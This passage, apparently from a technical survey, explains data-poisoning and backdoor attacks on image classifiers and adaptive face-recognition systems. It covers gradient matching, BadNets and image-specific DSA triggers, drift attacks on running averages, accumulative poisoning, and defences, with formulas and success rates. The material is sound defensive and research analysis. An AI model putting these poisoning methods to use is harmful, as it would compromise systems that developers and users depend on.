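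The gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so the method doesn't assume that the early layers stay fixed. Its weakness is that the attacker computes the gradients on their own trained network, while the developer's network starts from different random parameters and changes differently during training. Geiping nevertheless reports that the poison works on newly initialised networks. According to the paper, the method was the first to cause a chosen misclassification in modern deep networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet dataset.

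Gradient canceling, the attack from the previous section, has to keep the whole model bad even though all the clean images push training toward a better one. Gradient matching needs a wrong answer on only one image, so the clean images may do little to counteract it. This helps explain why gradient matching can work when 1 percent or less of the training images are poisoned.

### The attacks under common conditions

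The original papers used different networks, training methods, numbers of images and limits on pixel changes. Some tested only one pair of classes. To find out how much these differences mattered, Schwarzschild and colleagues first recreated each attack under roughly its original conditions, then changed one aspect at a time. They ran 100 trials for most tests, with random targets. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on CIFAR-10.

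| Set-up | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the original paper | 92 | 88 |
| Common training method with random flips and crops | 51 | 12 |
| ResNet-18 as the attacked network | 4 | 88 |
| Pixel changes limited to 8 of 255 levels | 7 | 80 |
| First training and fine-tuning on separate collections | 16 | 100 |
| Network type unknown to the attacker | 4 | 16 |
| Mirror image of the target | 7 | 40 |

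The second figure for flips and crops comes from the paper's appendix, but the main text gives 19.09 percent. Convex polytope already used ResNet-18, so the network is the same in that row.

Developers routinely flip and crop training images, which alters the poison each time the network trains on it and probably disrupts its carefully adjusted pixels. The original tests of both attacks also fine-tuned the network on images from the collection it had first trained on, which isn't how developers normally use transfer learning. Fine-tuning on images from a different collection made feature collision ineffective but helped convex polytope.

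The last row shows a serious problem for an attack on a face-recognition camera. The attacker prepares the poison for one exact photograph, which a camera at a door will never reproduce. Just mirroring the target cut the success rate of feature collision from 92 to 7 percent, and a new pose and different light would change the picture in other ways. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that these attacks threaten physical objects less than earlier work suggested.

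They also found that the poisoning rate is a poor measure of an attacker's resources. At 1 percent poison, the convex polytope attack succeeded every time with 5 poison images in a training set of 500, but only 26 percent of the time with 500 in 50,000. The success rate of feature collision rose from 46 to 78 percent over the same increase in size. A success rate at 1 percent poison is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the training set.

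Schwarzschild and colleagues then designed a common benchmark. It limits each pixel change to 8 of 255 levels, includes flips and crops, and uses separate image collections for initial training and fine-tuning. The attacker controls 1 percent of the images in both CIFAR-10 tests. In the tests on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the attacker controls 0.5 percent of the images in transfer learning and 0.25 percent in training from scratch. Results are given as the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

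| Attack | CIFAR-10, transfer, known network | CIFAR-10, transfer, unknown network | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, transfer, known network | TinyImageNet, transfer, unknown network | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22 | 7 | 1.3 | 49 | 2 | 4 |
| Convex polytope | 33 | 7 | 0.7 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85 | 8.5 | 2.3 | 100 | 10.5 | 44 |
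| Gradient matching | – | – | 26 | – | – | 32 |

Bullseye Polytope is a serious attack on transfer learning when the attacker knows the network that supplies the embeddings. When they don't, no method in the table succeeds in more than about 10 percent of attempts. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, only gradient matching has much success. Its 26 percent success rate is the average of 45 percent on ResNet-18, the type of network the attacker used to make the poison, and 25 and 8 percent on two other types. The two highest results for TinyImageNet from scratch, 44 and 32 percent, come from only 25 trials each, too few to tell which attack is better.

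An attacker who doesn't know the network can partly compensate by poisoning more images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues increased the poisoning rate in the CIFAR-10 transfer test to 10 percent, feature collision succeeded against unknown networks 17 percent of the time. Computing the poison on several networks at once raised the success rate to 69 percent.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set as each of the nine other classes. They poisoned 1 percent of the training data and trained eight networks for each of these 900 combinations. The average success rate was 78.94 percent, but 58.67 percent of the combinations succeeded on all eight networks, while 17.44 percent succeeded on fewer than 40 percent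 of them.

The average is much higher than the 45 percent that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured on the same type of network at the same poisoning rate. Xu and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data instead of 200 and attacked only airplanes, so the two figures don't show that the attack has improved.

Xu and colleagues suspected that images a clean network learns early and keeps getting right would be harder to poison. To measure this, they trained M clean networks for N passes each and checked every network's answer after every pass:

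EPA = (number of correct answers) / (M × N)

Each CIFAR-10 image's ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) score came from 4,000 answers, given by 100 networks over 40 passes each. Gradient matching succeeded in 47.28 percent of attempts against the 50 airplane images with the highest scores and 93.83 percent against the 50 with the lowest.

This comparison exaggerates the poison's effect, because clean networks often misclassify the lowest-scoring images anyway. The attack on one car "succeeded" in 98.61 percent of attempts, but the car's score was 0.0275, which means that clean networks already misclassified it more than 97 percent of the time.

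Two other comparisons are more convincing. In one, Xu and colleagues tried to make networks classify airplanes as birds. They chose two groups of targets for which clean networks were almost certain of the right answer by the end of training. Attacks succeeded 90.5 percent of the time in the group with an average EPA of 0.925, but only 46.8 percent in the group with an average of 0.996, so the networks' final confidence did not predict the difference. The other comparison used transfer learning and included only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye Polytope succeeded on 94.7 percent of the low-EPA targets and 49.8 percent of the high-EPA ones. Feature collision succeeded on 28.4 and 1.2 percent, respectively.

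The score is still a weak predictor of how easily most individual images can be poisoned. Across 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. It also failed on TinyImageNet, where the lowest-scoring images were sometimes the hardest to poison. Xu and colleagues attribute this failure to noisy training, because each class has only 500 images.

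Some target images remain difficult to attack even when more of the training images are poisoned. In a test on the ten highest-scoring images, raising the poisoning rate from 1 to 5 percent increased the success rate only from 63.8 to 72.5 percent. Attacks on the ten lowest-scoring images still succeeded 70 percent of the time at a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent.

The answer the attacker wants matters too. For ships, the average success rate was 93 percent for the easiest wrong class and 67 percent for the hardest. Xu and colleagues estimate this difficulty by taking one step from the clean parameters w in the direction that most quickly favours the wrong class:

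δ = the smallest η for which the network with parameters w − η × g gives the wrong class

Here g is the gradient of the loss for the target with the wrong label. A larger δ should mean a harder attack. When Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest wrong class for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, δ ranked the two correctly for eight. An attacker who only wants some image to be misclassified can look for an easy combination of image and wrong class, but one who needs a system to mistake a particular person for a particular colleague can't.

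### Backdoors

An attacker using a backdoor doesn't need to know the exact target image in advance, because they can add the trigger, a small pattern, to any image. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg described the basic method in *BadNets* in 2017. The attacker stamps the trigger on some training images, changes their labels to a chosen class and leaves the other images unchanged. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image while the objects behind it vary, so it is the easiest feature for the model to connect with the chosen label.

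Khan and Abusager used this method in the backdoor trials mentioned in the previous section. They put a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner of some pictures of digits or clothing and labelled them as class 0. After training, they put the same square on test images from the other nine classes. The share that the classifier assigned to class 0, called the attack success rate, was between 96.67 and 100 percent for all three classifiers, both image collections and poisoning rates of 5, 10 and 20 percent.

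Random label flips had barely affected the random forest, but it learned the MNIST backdoor perfectly when 5 percent of the training images were poisoned. Unlike the random flips, the backdoor's false labels were consistent, and they came with a feature that never appeared with a different label in the clean images.

Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, give a formula for this effect. Let ρ be the poisoning rate, p(x) how common image x is among clean images, and q(x) how common it is among images with the trigger. For a classifier that learns the poisoned data perfectly, the probability of the attacker's class c is

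P(c | x) = [(1 − ρ) p(x) P_clean(c | x) + ρ q(x)] / [(1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ q(x)]

where P_clean is the probability that a clean classifier would give. On an ordinary image, q(x) is close to zero and the formula reduces to the clean classifier's answer. On an image with a strange white square, p(x) is close to zero and the probability of class c approaches 1.

If the clean classifier assigns class c zero probability, the poisoned one chooses it once q(x) / p(x) exceeds (1 − ρ) / ρ. The image must therefore be more than 99 times as common among triggered images as among clean ones at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and more than 199 times as common at 0.5 percent. An image with a pattern that almost never occurs naturally easily exceeds both thresholds, so a backdoor can need very little poison. Real networks don't learn perfectly, so the formula is better at explaining the effect than at predicting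 exact rates.

A trigger can also cover the whole image. In the blended attack, another method from 2017, the attacker mixes each image x faintly with a fixed pattern k:

poison image = (1 − α)x + αk

A small α makes the pattern harder to see. The faint pattern resembles the overlay in Shafahi and colleagues' attack, but here the attacker must apply the pattern again during recognition. A trigger can also be a real object, such as glasses that an impostor wears in front of a camera.

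### Backdoors with correct labels

BadNets and the blended attack rely on false labels, which a careful person would notice. An attacker who can't change labels could stamp the trigger on ordinary photos of dogs and leave them labelled "dog", but training would tend to give the trigger little weight, since the dogs are recognisable without it.

The clean-label backdoor attack makes the poisoned images harder for a network to recognise. The attacker finds the small pixel change to each image that most increases a trained network's loss on the correct label, then adds the trigger. A picture of a dog still looks like a dog to a person, but its useful features are less reliable, so a network trained on it depends more on the trigger.

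The hidden-trigger attack uses feature collision to create a backdoor. The attacker adds a patch to an image of a fish, then makes a poisoned image of a dog whose embedding is close to that of the patched fish. The dog image is correctly labeled and has no visible patch. After training, the network should classify other images of fish with the patch as dogs, even though the patch never appeared in the training images.

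Schwarzschild and colleagues found that, in near-original conditions, the clean-label backdoor succeeded 86 percent of the time and the hidden trigger 69 percent. With random flips and crops and other common training practices, these rates fell to 1 and 11 percent, respectively. Flips and crops move a corner patch or cut it off, which may explain part of the fall. Shrinking the patch from 8 by 8 pixels to 3 by 3 also reduced the hidden trigger's success rate from 69 to 20 percent.

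On the same benchmark, the two attacks succeeded at most 10 percent of the time in transfer learning and less than 3 percent of the time when the network was trained from scratch. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, BadNets succeeded 100 percent of the time on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1 percent. The tests differ in other ways, but control over the labels is clearly a large advantage.

### Triggers fitted to each image

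In an attack published in May 2026, Wang and colleagues fit a different trigger to each poison image instead of repeating one fixed pattern. They train a generator network to produce the trigger from the image, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 levels. As in BadNets, the attacker then gives the altered image a false label.

The generator's design follows from the formula for P(c | x). A backdoor is strongest, and least disrupts the classifier's ordinary answers, where triggered images are common and clean ones are rare. One network estimates the ratio p(x) / q(x), and the generator uses this estimate to move its images into regions where clean images are rare. Because every change to the generator also changes q(x), the program alternately updates the estimate and the generator for 150 cycles.

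The table compares this attack, called DSA, with the two older ones in Wang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10. The middle columns give the attack success rate in percent at each of three poisoning rates, and the last column gives the range of accuracy on clean images across those rates.

| Attack | 0.5% poison | 1% poison | 5% poison | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100 | 100 | 100 | 91.3–92.1 |
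| Blended | 92.0 | 97.4 | 100 | 90.6–91.1 |
| DSA | 97.8 | 100 | 100 | 90.6–91.3 |

BadNets was already so effective that DSA could not improve on it here, but DSA's backdoor was harder to remove. When Wang and colleagues retrained the poisoned networks on a few clean images, a common way to remove a backdoor, BadNets' success rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 5.3 percent or less, while DSA's remained between 60.2 and 87.8 percent.

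To use the backdoor, the attacker has to run the generator on each new image and change its pixels before the classifier receives it. This is possible if they can upload a file. It would be much harder at a supervised camera, because the pixel pattern is calculated from the photograph and so can't be worn while the photograph is being taken.

### Why clean test accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

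Developers usually test a classifier on images they kept out of training. If none of those images contain the trigger, the test measures only how the classifier behaves without it. In Wang and colleagues' formula, clean accuracy depends on the answers where p(x) is large, while the backdoor mainly changes the answers where p(x) is close to zero. Two classifiers that agree on every ordinary test image could therefore still disagree on every image that contains the trigger.

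In Khan and Abusager's results, backdoor poisoning barely changed accuracy on clean images. Logistic regression scored 90.05 percent on 2,000 clean MNIST digits without poison and 90.10 percent with 5 percent backdoor poison, a difference of one digit. Yet when the white trigger square was added, the poisoned classifier labelled 98.56 percent of the digits from other classes as 0. Testing it on more clean digits would measure its clean accuracy more precisely but would not reveal the effect of the square.

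Poisoning sometimes lowers clean accuracy. The largest loss in Khan and Abusager's backdoor trials was 3.3 percentage points, for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST with 20 percent poison. They could measure this loss because they had also trained a clean classifier. A developer who has only the poisoned data would see a score of 73.35 percent and might take it for the normal accuracy of a simple classifier on a difficult task.

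Adding the trigger to a few test images could expose the backdoor, but the developer doesn't know which pattern, position or object to try. With DSA, there isn't a single pattern to find. Detection methods therefore have to look for indirect signs in the training images or the network.

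## What changes when the poison is fed in gradually?

The attacks described so far are static. The training program usually shuffles the images too, so the attacker can't choose the order in which the program uses the poisoned ones.

Many systems keep learning after release because the things they classify change, as when spammers invent new wording or faces age. Updating a model as each new sample or small batch arrives is called online learning, whether or not the internet is involved. Online learning lets an attacker submit a sample, watch how the system responds and choose the next one accordingly. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, argue that this may make online poisoning more severe than poisoning a fixed collection of data. A failed attempt also matters less, because another update will follow.

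Each poisoned sample can look normal because the system judges it against a model that earlier samples have already shifted. By the time the attacker submits a sample that the original system would have rejected, the current one accepts it. A check that compares new samples only with the current model will therefore pass every one of them.

### How far a running average can drift

The simplest model that keeps learning is an average. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how fast an attacker can shift the average. They studied programs that detect unusual web traffic, but the same geometry applies to any list of numbers, including a face embedding.

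The system stores the centre c, which is the mean of n normal samples. It accepts a new sample x if x lies within a distance r of the centre, and then updates the centre:

new c = c + (x − c) / n

If n stays fixed, each new sample counts for one nth of the new centre, and the influence of older samples fades. The attacker wants to move the centre toward a chosen sample that is too far away for the system to accept. They can submit new samples but can't edit the stored ones.

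An accepted sample is at most r from the centre, so it can move the centre by at most r/n. To get the full r/n in the right direction, the attacker places the sample at the very edge of the accepted region, on the line toward their goal. The accepted region then moves by r/n as well, and the attacker can place the next sample that much farther along. After i samples, the centre has moved i × r/n. Covering a distance D therefore takes

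i = nD / r

samples, rounded up to a whole number.

The result is very different if the system forgets nothing. The centre is then the mean of all the samples so far, and n grows by one with each new sample. The first attack sample moves the centre by r/(n + 1), the second by r/(n + 2), and so on. After i samples, the total is

r × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)] ≤ r × ln(1 + i/n)

The inequality holds because each fraction is smaller than the corresponding slice of area under the curve 1/x, and those areas add up to the logarithm. To cover a distance D, the attacker needs at least

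i ≥ n × (exp(D/r) − 1)

samples. The effort now grows exponentially with the distance.

If a centre is the average of 10 samples, an attacker who wants to move it by 2r needs 20 samples with a fixed memory, because each one moves it by r/10. If the average includes every past sample, the bound is 10 × (e² − 1), or about 63.9, so the attacker needs at least 64. Adding up the fractions exactly gives 68. The next table covers other distances, again with n = 10.

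| Distance to cover | Samples needed, fixed memory | Samples needed, nothing forgotten |
|---|---|---|
| r | 10 | 19 |
| 2r | 20 | 68 |
| 3r | 30 | 201 |
| 5r | 50 | 1,549 |

The attacker only has to move the centre to within r of their own sample, because the system accepts any sample that close. If the sample starts 2r away, the centre has to move by only r, so the first row of the table applies.

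Both formulas are proportional to n, so a centre based on more samples is harder to move. With 100 initial samples, moving the centre by 2r takes 200 attack samples if the system has a fixed memory and at least 639 if it discards no samples. An attacker who starts soon after enrolment, when the centre is based on only a few samples, therefore needs far fewer attack samples.

Nelson and Joseph had already found the exponential growth in 2006, a reassuring result for defenders. But a system that keeps all its past data adapts more and more slowly to genuine changes, and adapting to them was the reason for updating it. Keeping only a fixed amount of data restores the ability to adapt, but Kloft and Laskov showed that it also removes the exponential protection.

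Kloft and Laskov also tried other ways of deleting old samples. A system can store its n samples separately and delete one whenever a new one arrives. If it deletes a sample at random, the centre still drifts by r/n per attack sample on average. They also simulated deleting the stored sample nearest to the new one, using 100 initial samples and 500 attack samples. The drift was still linear, even though an attacker who submits many similar samples would mostly replace their own. It was slow when each sample had only a few features, but with many features the centre moved faster than under the simple fixed-memory rule.

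In a test on recorded web traffic, researchers used the nearest-sample rule with 250 initial samples and tried to get 20 kinds of malicious request accepted. No attack needed more than about 88 poison samples, roughly 35 percent of the initial number.

### When genuine samples arrive too

These calculations assume that every new sample comes from the attacker. In practice, genuine samples also arrive and pull the centre back. Suppose a share ν of the new samples comes from the attacker, the rest are centred on average on the original position, and the centre has already drifted by D. An attack sample moves it forward by r/n, while a genuine one moves it back by D/n on average. The expected change per sample is

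[νr − (1 − ν)D] / n

The drift stops when the two pulls balance, which happens at

D = r × ν / (1 − ν)

Genuine samples pull the centre back more strongly as it moves away from them, while the pull of an attack sample never exceeds r/n. The gradient-canceling attack on fixed training sets had to overcome a similar balance between clean and poison images.

An attacker who supplies 5 percent of the samples can move the centre by only about 0.05r on average, however long they continue. With 20 percent they can move it by 0.25r, and with half the samples by r. Moving it by 2r, as in the earlier example, takes two thirds of the samples. A longer memory slows the drift but doesn't reduce how far the centre finally moves, because the formula doesn't include the memory size n.

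This limit depends on the system continuing to accept genuine samples. As the centre moves, some of them will fall outside the accepted region, and the system will reject them. They then stop pulling the centre back, and the attack gets easier. Kloft and Laskov therefore added a safeguard: if the share of genuine samples rejected exceeds a limit α, the system returns to a safe earlier state and stops updating for a while. The expected drift is then at most

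r × [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

With ν at 5 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this is about 0.058r, compared with 0.053r if the system accepts every genuine sample. A small α therefore preserves most of the protection.

The formula was accurate in tests on the web traffic. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker would need between 5.5 and 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on which of the 20 kinds of malicious request was used. They then simulated an attack with one of the hardest kinds, which they had calculated would need 15.2 percent. The attack failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent.

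The limit assumes that genuine and attack samples arrive in random order. A busy website receives genuine requests steadily, but a stored face may receive no genuine samples for days. If an attacker can submit 20 samples in a row while the rightful user is away, no genuine samples pull the centre back, and the earlier formula for a fixed memory applies. The limit is also an average, so a centre with a memory of only ten samples can move some distance past it by chance.

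### From web traffic to faces and adaptive networks

In 2012, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues, in *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, applied the two formulas to a system that updates its record of a person's face. Their system doesn't use a distance limit directly. It computes a matching score,

s = 1 / (1 + distance)

and updates the record if s is at least a threshold θ. This is the same as requiring the distance to be at most 1/θ − 1, so the radius in the formulas should be

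r = 1/θ − 1

Biggio and colleagues use this radius, r, correctly when they describe where to place each attack sample. But their printed formulas for the number of samples divide the distance by θ instead of r. If θ is 0.8, the radius is 0.25, and covering a distance of 0.5 with n = 10 takes 20 samples. The printed formula gives 7. If the developer raises θ to 0.9, the radius shrinks to about 0.11 and the attack needs 45 samples, but the printed formula gives 6. The formula therefore wrongly implies that a stricter threshold makes the attack easier.

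Running averages also occur inside neural networks. Many networks rescale their internal values using means and spreads measured during training. Some systems re-estimate these means and spreads from the images they receive in use, which is a simple form of test-time adaptation. If each new batch counts for a tenth of the new estimate, the update has the same form as the fixed-memory rule with n = 10. Such a system needs no labels, so an attacker only has to submit images, and there may be no acceptance test to limit the size of each step. However, the derivation only describes how far an average moves, and can't be used to predict the output of a network with many layers once its internal averages have shifted.

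In continual learning, a developer trains one model on a sequence of new tasks or classes. The updates are usually ordinary training steps on labelled batches, so attacks on online classifiers are a closer guide.

### Choosing when to poison a classifier

A classifier that learns online takes one training step for each new example. Each example changes the starting point for all later steps, so the effect of a poison image depends on when it arrives.

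Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, examined when an attacker should alter the training data. They trained linear classifiers on streams of 400 examples, including MNIST 1s and 7s and pictures of sandals and boots, with each picture reduced to 50 numbers. The attacker knew the whole stream in advance and could change a limited number of examples.

The attacker's aim depends on when the classifier is used. If the developer uses it only after training, the attacker wants to raise its final error. If it is already in use while it learns, the attacker wants to raise its total error over the whole learning period.

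Wang and Chaudhuri tested three ways of choosing which examples to change. The first repeatedly picks the example whose alteration would do the most damage at that moment. The second changes a block of consecutive examples and searches for the best position for the block. The third, called "teach and reinforce", makes some of its allowed changes at the start of the stream to mislead the classifier and spreads the rest evenly to keep it misled.

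The first two attacks worked best against the finished classifier, and "teach and reinforce" worked best overall against a classifier in use. The attacks were highly effective except on a simple artificial data set. The best of them did more damage than flipped labels or poison placed at random by an attacker who ignored the order of the stream.

The best time to insert poison also depended on how the developer set the step size. When the step size stayed constant or shrank slowly, attacks on the finished classifier concentrated on the end of the stream, which left the classifier little time to recover. They concentrated on the beginning when the step size shrank quickly, in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the examples so far. On that schedule, the 400th step is 400 times smaller than the first for a gradient of the same size, so later clean examples can do little to correct early damage.

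All three attacks did the most harm under the quick schedule. Wang and Chaudhuri suggest that a classifier is vulnerable when it depends heavily on a few examples. They recommend averaging the classifiers from the most recent half of the steps, but did not test this. Steps that shrink over time, like a running average that keeps all past data, make it harder for an attacker who arrives late to change the model. However, shrinking steps give more power to an attacker who is present from the start.

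### Planning without knowing the future

A real attacker doesn't know which examples will arrive next. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, whose 2019 paper appeared in its published version in 2020, removed that assumption. Their attacker sees each example as it arrives, knows the current model and how it updates, and can replace the example before the model learns from it. At each step t, the attacker pays a cost:

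cost = λ × harm(θₜ) + change(zₜ, aₜ)

θₜ stands for the model's parameters, zₜ is the genuine example, and aₜ is the one the attacker substitutes. The second term grows with the size of the alteration. The first is low when the model is in the state the attacker wants. It could be the distance between the current parameters and those of a chosen bad model, or the loss on a particular image with the attacker's label. The number λ sets the balance between them.

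A greedy attacker would minimise this cost one step at a time, and so might pass up a small alteration now that would make later ones much more effective. Zhang and colleagues instead minimise the sum of present and future costs, giving less weight to costs further ahead. They treat the attack as a problem in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system, with the model as the system and the poison as the input that steers it.

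The attacker doesn't know the future examples, so they guess them by drawing from the examples already seen. They plan the best series of alterations for the guessed examples, carry out only the first, observe the next real example and the updated model, and plan again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Because the attacker replans at every step, they aren't committed to a bad plan when a guess is wrong.

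For data drawn from a finite collection, Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse this attacker can do than one who knows how common each example is. The limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples the attacker has observed, so observing four times as many halves it. The attacker can therefore plan better by watching for longer. In a second version of the attack, a reinforcement-learning program uses trial and error to learn a general rule for choosing alterations, without needing the formula for the model's updates. Zhang and colleagues report near-optimal results for both versions.

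*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) describes existing attacks on classifiers in continuous use as either needing too much computation for long streams of data with many features or requiring knowledge of the whole clean stream. Its experiments use a method that needs less computation. The attacker picks a bad model in advance and controls a random tenth of the positions in the stream. At each of these positions, the attacker computes an example that pushes the current model toward the bad one.

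### Quiet preparation and sudden damage

If accuracy falls with every poisoned update, a developer who monitors it can stop training before the damage becomes severe. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack designed to avoid this. The attacker first keeps accuracy close to normal while moving the model into a state in which one more update will do great harm. The images used for that last update are called the trigger batch. This batch takes effect during training and damages the model's answers in general, unlike a backdoor trigger.

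The attack relies on the same approximation as gradient matching. Let g_val be the gradient of the loss on a set of clean validation images, and g_trig the gradient on the trigger batch. If the model takes one step of size β on the trigger batch, then

change in validation loss ≈ −β (g_val · g_trig)

In normal training, the dot product is positive and the loss falls. Suppose a model has two parameters and the gradients are (3, 1) and (2, 1). Their dot product is 7, so a step of size 0.1 lowers the validation loss by about 0.7. If the attacker can bring the model to a state where the second gradient is (−4, 2), the dot product becomes −10, and the same step raises the loss by about 1. The validation loss before the step can be the same in both cases, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy or loss would miss the difference.

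At each step of the quiet phase, the attacker alters the incoming images so that their gradient points as nearly as possible in the direction of

g_clean + λ × ∇(g_val · g_trig)

The first term, g_clean, is the gradient that the unaltered images would have given, and following it keeps accuracy normal. The second term is how the dot product changes as each parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters against the gradient, so including this term lowers the dot product and makes the trigger batch more harmful. A larger λ speeds up the preparation but makes it harder to keep accuracy normal.

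In their most dramatic result, Pang and colleagues first trained ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images. After 1,000 subtly poisoned updates, its accuracy was 82.09 percent. One further update on a clean batch cut it to 27.66 percent. Without the earlier poisoned updates, a single poisoned batch cut accuracy only from 83.38 to 72.07 percent.

But this experiment simulated federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send proposed changes to a shared model. The attacker altered those changes directly rather than the images, which is closer to model poisoning than to data poisoning under the NIST definition. This gives the attacker much more freedom, because the changes are a long list of numbers, with no picture for anyone to inspect.

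When the attacker could alter only images, the damage was much smaller. The next table gives the accuracy of the same type of network before and after the last update. "Altered" means Pang and colleagues changed each pixel of the trigger batch by up to a tenth of the full brightness range.

| Preparation and trigger batch | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % |
|---|---|---|
| No preparation, clean batch | 83.38 | 84.07 |
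| No preparation, altered batch | 83.38 | 80.52 |
| Quiet phase, clean batch | 80.90 | 76.94 |
| Quiet phase, altered batch | 81.20 | 74.29 |
| Quiet phase, altered batch recomputed throughout | 81.16 | 70.13 |

The preparation increases the accuracy lost to the altered batch from less than 3 percentage points to about 7, or to 11 if the attacker keeps recomputing that batch as the model changes. None of these drops is close to the collapse to 27.66 percent. Pang and colleagues increased the largest drop slightly, to 11.99 points, by raising a setting called momentum, which controls how strongly earlier training steps influence the next one. An attacker who only supplies images couldn't change that setting.

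The assumptions are strong in both cases. The attacker knows all the model's parameters at every step and tailors the preparation to a particular trigger batch, so they must either supply that batch or know its contents in advance. In the main image trials, they also alter every image that arrives during the quiet phase. Pang and colleagues note that two passes through altered data after 40 through clean data make up only 4.76 percent of the images used in training. That figure understates the access required, since the attacker controls everything the model learns from during those two passes.

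Controlling less of the stream weakens the attack but doesn't stop it. In a separate series of image trials, the last update lowered accuracy by 12.03 points when the attacker altered every image in each batch, and by 6.23 points, from 81.37 to 75.14 percent, when the attacker altered only a tenth of the images.

A developer can also limit the damage by gradient clipping, which shrinks any update above a set size. The attack that cut accuracy to 27.66 percent with a limit of 10 left it at 69.54 percent with a limit of 1 and 80.98 percent with a limit of 0.1. Clipping also shrinks useful updates, which slows learning. Without clipping, a sufficiently amplified poisoned update cut accuracy to 10.18 percent with no preparation, about what random guessing achieves with ten classes. The quiet phase lets the attacker do serious damage with smaller updates that might pass such a limit.

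### Detecting the attack from changes in the model

The altered images in the quiet phase are hard to detect one by one. When Pang and colleagues tested four methods of finding unusual data, these images looked more normal than ordinary poison images. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023), Zhu, Guo and colleagues looked for signs of the attack in the model's history instead. The attacker computes each alteration for the model at that moment, so an older copy of the model may respond to the altered image quite differently.

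Their measure, called memorization discrepancy, is

discrepancy = D(f(x; θ_old), f(x; θ_now))

where f(x; θ) is the list of class probabilities that the model with parameters θ gives for image x. D measures how much the two lists differ and is zero if they are identical. The developer can calculate it without knowing what the image looked like before any alteration.

An older copy of the model usually separates poison images from clean ones more clearly than a recent copy does. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10, comparing the current model with a copy from 4 passes earlier gave an average discrepancy of 0.43 for clean images and 0.73 for poison images. With a copy from 28 passes earlier, the averages were 0.73 and 4.02. For VGG-11, the poison average was lower than the clean average at an interval of 4 passes, and was clearly higher only at 28 passes or more.

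Zhu and colleagues built a defence on this measure. If an image's discrepancy exceeds a threshold, the program adjusts the pixels to make the image easier to recognise as its given label, until the discrepancy falls below the threshold. It then trains the network on the corrected image. The table compares this defence with others on CIFAR-10. The network started at 86.3 percent accuracy, and the clean results come from training on 100 further batches without poison.

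| Defence | Clean stream, % | After the quiet phase, % | After the trigger batch, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4 | 75.7 | 50.4 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2 | 79.7 | 75.1 |
| Correcting every image | 77.2 | 80.1 | 75.3 |
| Correcting suspicious images | 84.7 | 81.2 | 77.3 |

All three defences prevented most of the sudden damage. Selective correction did best under attack, but it beat clipping by only 2.2 points, and clipping was more accurate on the clean stream. Selective correction has a clearer advantage over correcting every image, because indiscriminate correction spoils many clean images.

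The attack in this test was also easier to notice than the one Pang and colleagues described. The undefended network reached the monitor's warning level after one poisoned batch and had lost more than ten points before the trigger batch arrived. The defended networks reached the warning level after three batches. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the defence would perform against a thousand carefully hidden updates.

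An attacker who knows about the comparison can try to keep the discrepancy low. Zhu and colleagues tested this by adding a constraint based on the older model to the attack. Without the constraint, the trigger batch cut an undefended network's accuracy from 81.4 to 51.3 percent. With the strictest constraint, accuracy fell only from 80.3 to 74.9 percent, so keeping the discrepancy low eliminated most of the damage. The test covers only one way of doing this and doesn't provide a certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within a stated limit can succeed.

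Legitimate learning also makes the current model differ from the old one, so the discrepancy of clean images rises over time. Zhu and colleagues therefore raise the threshold as training continues. On CIFAR-10 it starts at 0.5 and increases by 0.02 with each batch, reaching 2.5 after 100 batches. An attacker might be able to exploit the rising threshold by keeping the early alterations very small, but their experiments did not test this.

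## Can a stored face template be taken over step by step?

The maker of a phone with face recognition trains one neural network on many people's faces before the phone goes on sale. The phone uses that network to turn pictures into embeddings, without retraining it for each owner. Each owner has a separate *template*, a stored record of their face with which the phone compares each new picture. An outsider will rarely have access to the network's training data, but anyone who picks up the phone can show it a face. If the phone adds accepted pictures to the template, showing it faces may be enough to poison the template.

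### Enrolment, matching and updates

At enrolment, a face-recognition system takes one or more pictures of the user, computes their embeddings and stores these as the template, either separately or as an average called the centroid. Later, someone claims to be that user by typing a name or picking up the user's phone. The system takes a new picture, scores how closely its embedding matches the template, and accepts the person if the score reaches a set threshold.

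The *false accept rate* is the share of attempts by other people that the system wrongly accepts, and the *false reject rate* is the share of the user's own attempts that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the first and raises the second. Researchers often compare systems by their *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where the two rates are the same. These figures normally come from tests in which the other people are strangers who show the camera their own faces, so they are of little use for judging the risk from someone who has prepared an attack.

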